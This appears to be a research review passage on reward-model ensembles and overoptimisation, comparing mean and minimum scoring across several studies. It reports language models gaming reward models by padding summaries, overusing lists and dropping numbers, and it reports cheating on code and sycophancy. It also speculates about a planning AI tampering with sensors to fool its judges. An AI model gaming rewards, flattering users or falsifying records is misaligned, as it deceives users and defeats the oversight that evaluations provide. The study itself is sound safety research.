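Language models learn from general text during *pretraining*, and engineers then *fine-tune* them for a particular job. Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether it matters if reward models start to differ during pretraining or only during fine-tuning. At each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), they pretrained five models with different seeds. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles accurately. This gave them 25 reward models for each size and task.

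The 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar text, but they diverged on text selected by a search. In one test, a 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries and gave its choices an average score of 2.88. Models with the same pretraining scored those choices at 2.63, and models with different pretraining scored them at 2.35. Models that shared the picker's pretraining therefore revealed less than half as much overrating as the others.

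Ensembles of five models showed the same pattern. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which a larger reward model preferred the selected response to one from the language model before optimisation. The search covered 64 responses for Reddit summaries and 32 for the assistant.

| Scores used to pick the response | Reddit, 220M models | Reddit, 3B models | Assistant, 3B models |
|---|---|---|---|
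| Single reward model | 68.5 | 85.3 | 77.9 |
| Mean, different fine-tuning seeds | 70.0 | 87.3 | 80.5 |
| Mean, different pretraining seeds | 72.1 | 90.0 | 81.6 |
| Minimum, different pretraining seeds | 72.7 | 88.3 | 79.2 |

The minimum beat a single reward model every time, but with the larger models it did worse than the mean. On the assistant task, its gain was about a third of the mean's. It slightly beat the mean only with small models on Reddit summaries, where Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that variance among the models is a bigger problem.

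Their reinforcement-learning results cover the mean, the median and the mean minus the standard deviation, but not the minimum. On the assistant task with the smallest reward models, halving the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the judge's score from 1.03 to −0.35 for a single model and from 1.75 to 1.22 for the mean of a pretraining ensemble. With 770-million-parameter models, the same change lowered the single model's score from 1.83 to 1.51 but raised the ensemble's from 2.10 to 2.29. Pretraining diversity therefore allowed more optimisation before quality declined, but did not always prevent a decline.

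### Exploits that fooled every member

Eisenstein and colleagues also examined what the language models had learned to write. They found five habits that had spread during reinforcement learning although the human preference data gave little or no support for them:

- The assistant wrote lists. About 8% of responses in the preference data contained one, whether people had preferred or rejected the response. After training, the share was about 50%.
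- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and the longest stretch they shared with the original post also doubled. People had preferred slightly longer summaries and slightly more copying, and training greatly exaggerated both.
- News summaries became shorter and left out numbers. A summary that makes fewer specific claims has fewer chances to be wrong, so all the reward models for accuracy favoured this.

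The ensembles in this part of the study averaged the scores of reward models with different pretraining seeds. Using the minimum instead might have reduced the share of lists somewhat, because only three of the five reward models led to such a high share when used alone. It probably would not have prevented the longer Reddit summaries or the vaguer news summaries, since training on any one of the five produced them.

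These are measured examples of shared errors. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that they occur because ensembles signal uncertainty well for close decisions but underestimate it far from the training data. Reinforcement learning moves the language model into that region, where the reward models may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

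Both studies found that an ensemble usually beats a single reward model, but they reached different conclusions about whether it eliminates overoptimisation. The source of the labels probably explains most of the difference. Coste and colleagues trained their reward models on a gold model's labels and evaluated the results with the same gold model. For the Reddit and assistant tasks, Eisenstein and colleagues used human judgements, which can contain biases that every reward model learns.

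The judges also differed. Eisenstein and colleagues used both a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those data. Evaluation with PaLM 2 revealed more exploitation of the reward models in reinforcement learning, so a judge that shares their training data can make the results look better than they are.

The two teams also measured reinforcement learning differently. Coste and colleagues tracked scores during a training run, while Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate language model roughly to completion for each penalty weight. They point out that a model partway through training may not yet have found the highest reward available at that distance from its original behaviour.

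Search pressure does not explain why the studies' best-of-n results disagree, because the more optimistic study searched much harder, with n up to 12,500 compared with at most 64 in the other. The free constant in reward models may have mattered more, since only Eisenstein and colleagues describe a step to control it.

### Cheaper ensembles and fresh agents

Running five full reward models takes a lot of memory. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) instead gave one shared network three scoring layers and used the lowest of their scores. In reinforcement learning with a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, this did about as well as taking the minimum over three separate reward models, and much better than using a single one. It also needed one pass through the reward-training data instead of the three needed for separate models.

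That result is encouraging about computing needs but provides little evidence about shared errors. Three scoring layers on one network have even more in common than separate models with the same pretraining. The gold model was also a larger model from the same family as the reward model, so it may have missed the same flaws.

A reward model can also look sound because nobody has tried to optimise it from a different starting point. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained a reward function on comparisons of agents' behaviour while the agents gathered experience. They then froze the reward function and trained new agents on it from scratch.

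On a simulated running robot, the original agents did better when they had more practice between comparisons, but the new agents did worse. McKinney and colleagues suspect that a skilled agent mostly supplies examples of good behaviour, so the reward function gets little information about the bad behaviour a beginner tries.

In a small grid world with two rooms, the true reward came from staying in the inside room. The original agents rarely visited the other room, so the reward learned for that room was largely arbitrary and sometimes very high. Many new agents trained on a single learned reward function pursued these false rewards and earned almost nothing. When trained on an ensemble of five, every new agent did at least as well as the original one. The ensemble used the mean of its reward functions, so the result supports combining reward functions but not taking the minimum in particular.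 The experiment also shows that a set of reward functions that has worked with one agent still needs to be tested with another.

### The minimum against the mean

It is puzzling that the minimum so rarely beats the mean if it protects against any reward model that is badly wrong. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive both from the soft minimum discussed earlier, writing β for 1/k. An imagined opponent may shift weight towards the lowest scores, and β sets the penalty for doing so. The result approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β shrinks. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

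Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response at 8 and the other two score it at 0. The mean is 6.4 and the minimum is 0. With β = 1, the formula gives about 1.6. Subtracting the whole variance from the mean gives −3.84, which is lower than any of the ten scores and so too cautious even for a worst-case estimate.

Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the KL penalty. When the penalty is strong, the mean and the minimum play nearly the same role, and the mean is good enough. The minimum suits cases in which a reward model could be arbitrarily wrong. It can do worse than the mean when an ensemble is small or its members are highly correlated, which they attribute to its discarding all but one score. The paper contains no experiments.

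*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) compared the rules on school mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers exactly. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and five reward models scored them on a common scale. At least one answer was right on about 44 of the 120 test problems. The minimum picked a right answer on 13 problems, the mean on 12 and the best single reward model on 9. None of the six selection rules was reliably better than the mean. The language model was very weak and the study used only one task, so the comparison could have missed a moderate advantage for the minimum.

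### How much independent evidence a panel provides

Many developers now use language models as judges, which makes large panels easy to assemble. Several 2026 studies have measured how much independent evidence such panels contain. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging their scores reduces error as much as averaging

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent judges would. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, so they were worth 2.18 independent ones. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel to check product labels for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were worth 3.51, and about 2.9 on a set of comparisons about safety.

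Adding more judges of the same kind would barely help. With a correlation of 0.36 between judges, the figure in *SynthAVE*, even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 2.8 independent judges. Judges from different model families add more because their errors had a correlation of 0.34, compared with 0.53 for judges from the same family.

The more important number for the worst-case rule is how often all the judges are wrong together. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In about half of these shared mistakes, the judges reported a contradiction that wasn't there.

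Nobody was searching for items that would fool the panel. If 5.1% of a language model's bad responses fooled every judge, a batch of 32 bad responses would have an 81% chance of containing at least one that fooled them all.

Designers also cannot detect a shared error from the panel's scores alone, so they need some evidence from outside the panel. Suppose five judges all score a response at 8. Its true quality may be 8, or it may be 3 and all five judges may have overrated it by 5. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that moving any amount from the shared error to the true quality leaves every score and every disagreement between judges unchanged.

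### Pessimism without an ensemble

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) keeps the caution of the worst-case rule but uses a single reward model, fine-tuned to give low scores to responses it might otherwise overrate. A language model trained with it did better without a KL penalty than with one, whereas Coste's ensembles still needed a small penalty.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) adapts a method for recognising unfamiliar inputs. One network learns to predict another's output on familiar data, so a large prediction error suggests that an input is unfamiliar and should get a lower score. The paper proves that lowering scores in this way improves on ordinary best-of-n sampling, but only in a simplified model that it does not present as realistic.

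*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) considers reward functions that have an assumed correlation with the proxy, then optimises for the worst case among them. Designers must choose that correlation, and the paper searches values from 0.1 to 0.9 in each environment. The method assigns the lowest feasible reward to situations absent from the data, which makes it very cautious about anything new.

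Other researchers search for exploits and train against them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) looks for responses that a reward model scores above an ordinary good response, but whose scores are highly uncertain according to a measure computed from two reward models. The researchers added about 1,000 of these responses to the training data as rejected responses, retrained the reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked.

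This resembles Maxwell's proposal to invent a critic for each winning plan. It improves on a fixed set of reward models, but a failed attack shows only that this particular attack has stopped working. Because the attack searches for uncertainty, it is likely to miss responses that both models confidently overrate, and taking the minimum score does not guard against those.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains one model to exploit rewards and another to detect the exploitation. Training the first model to cheat on coding tasks raised its rate of *sycophancy*, telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training it to be sycophantic raised its rate of cheating on code from 4.2% to 28.3%.

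Detection carried over less well. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, auditors scored 0.75 to 0.77 when trained on sycophancy and tested on excessive length, or the reverse, but only 0.55 to 0.62 when one of the two exploits involved code. An auditor trained on known exploits may therefore be little help against a new kind.

As of late 2026, there is a good case for using several reward models but only a weak one for taking their minimum score. The minimum has done best with small reward models and random label errors, and direct comparisons show no sign of a large advantage over the mean in other settings. None of these comparisons used a frontier language model or a candidate set built to have veto coverage. They mostly tested near-copies of one reward model, which is a poor version of what the rule's proponents have in mind.

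### A checklist for judging a test

Someone reading a new claim that the minimum prevents exploitation can check five things.

1. *How independent is the judge?* A judge that wrote the training labels, or learned from the same ones, can miss the errors that matter most. Exact checks are best where they exist. Otherwise, researchers should use at least two unrelated judges and report whether they agree. Afrin and Shihab found that two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so there the choice of judge could have reversed a result.
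2. *Where does the diversity come from?* Different fine-tuning seeds provide the least and different pretraining provides more. If every member learned from the same human ratings, none of these differences will remove the raters' own mistakes.
3. *How hard did the search push?* The report should give n or the KL divergence, and show the judge's score along the whole way and not only at the end. KL figures from best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning are not directly comparable. A test with a newly trained language model on the frozen reward models is a useful addition.
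4. *How often does one member set the minimum?* With five similar reward models, each should do so about 20% of the time. If one does so 90% of the time, the experiment is close to a test of that model alone.
5. *Do the members agree on known bad outputs?* Researchers can collect padded summaries, needless lists, evasive answers and successful attacks, and pair each with an honest response to the same prompt. They should then count how often every member prefers the bad one. Even 300 representative pairs without such a case would leave room for a rate of nearly 1%.

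### From chatbot responses to plans

Even a test that passes all five checks would provide little evidence about an AI that makes long-term plans. The reward models in these experiments can read everything they score. Anyone can tell that a summary is padded by reading it, but the value of a plan depends on what happens after the AI carries it out. Judges of plans have to predict the consequences or rely on records, which an AI might falsify by tampering with cameras or sensors. The language models in these experiments had no cameras or sensors to tamper with.

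The tests also need a judge that is better than the system being tested. Coste's gold model had five times as many parameters as the language model it judged. If a planner is more capable than every available judge, nobody can see the true score start to fall, so overoptimisation looks like steady improvement.

A larger n does not make up for this, because a small language model generates all 12,500 responses without any information about the reward models that score them. A more capable system could work out what raises each reward model's score and write one response that gets a high score from all of them.

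The rule's failures in these tests are therefore more informative than its successes. If a small language model can get high scores from five reward models by writing longer summaries, a more capable one presumably can too. But a better search might quickly find an exploit that the small model missed in 12,500 tries.
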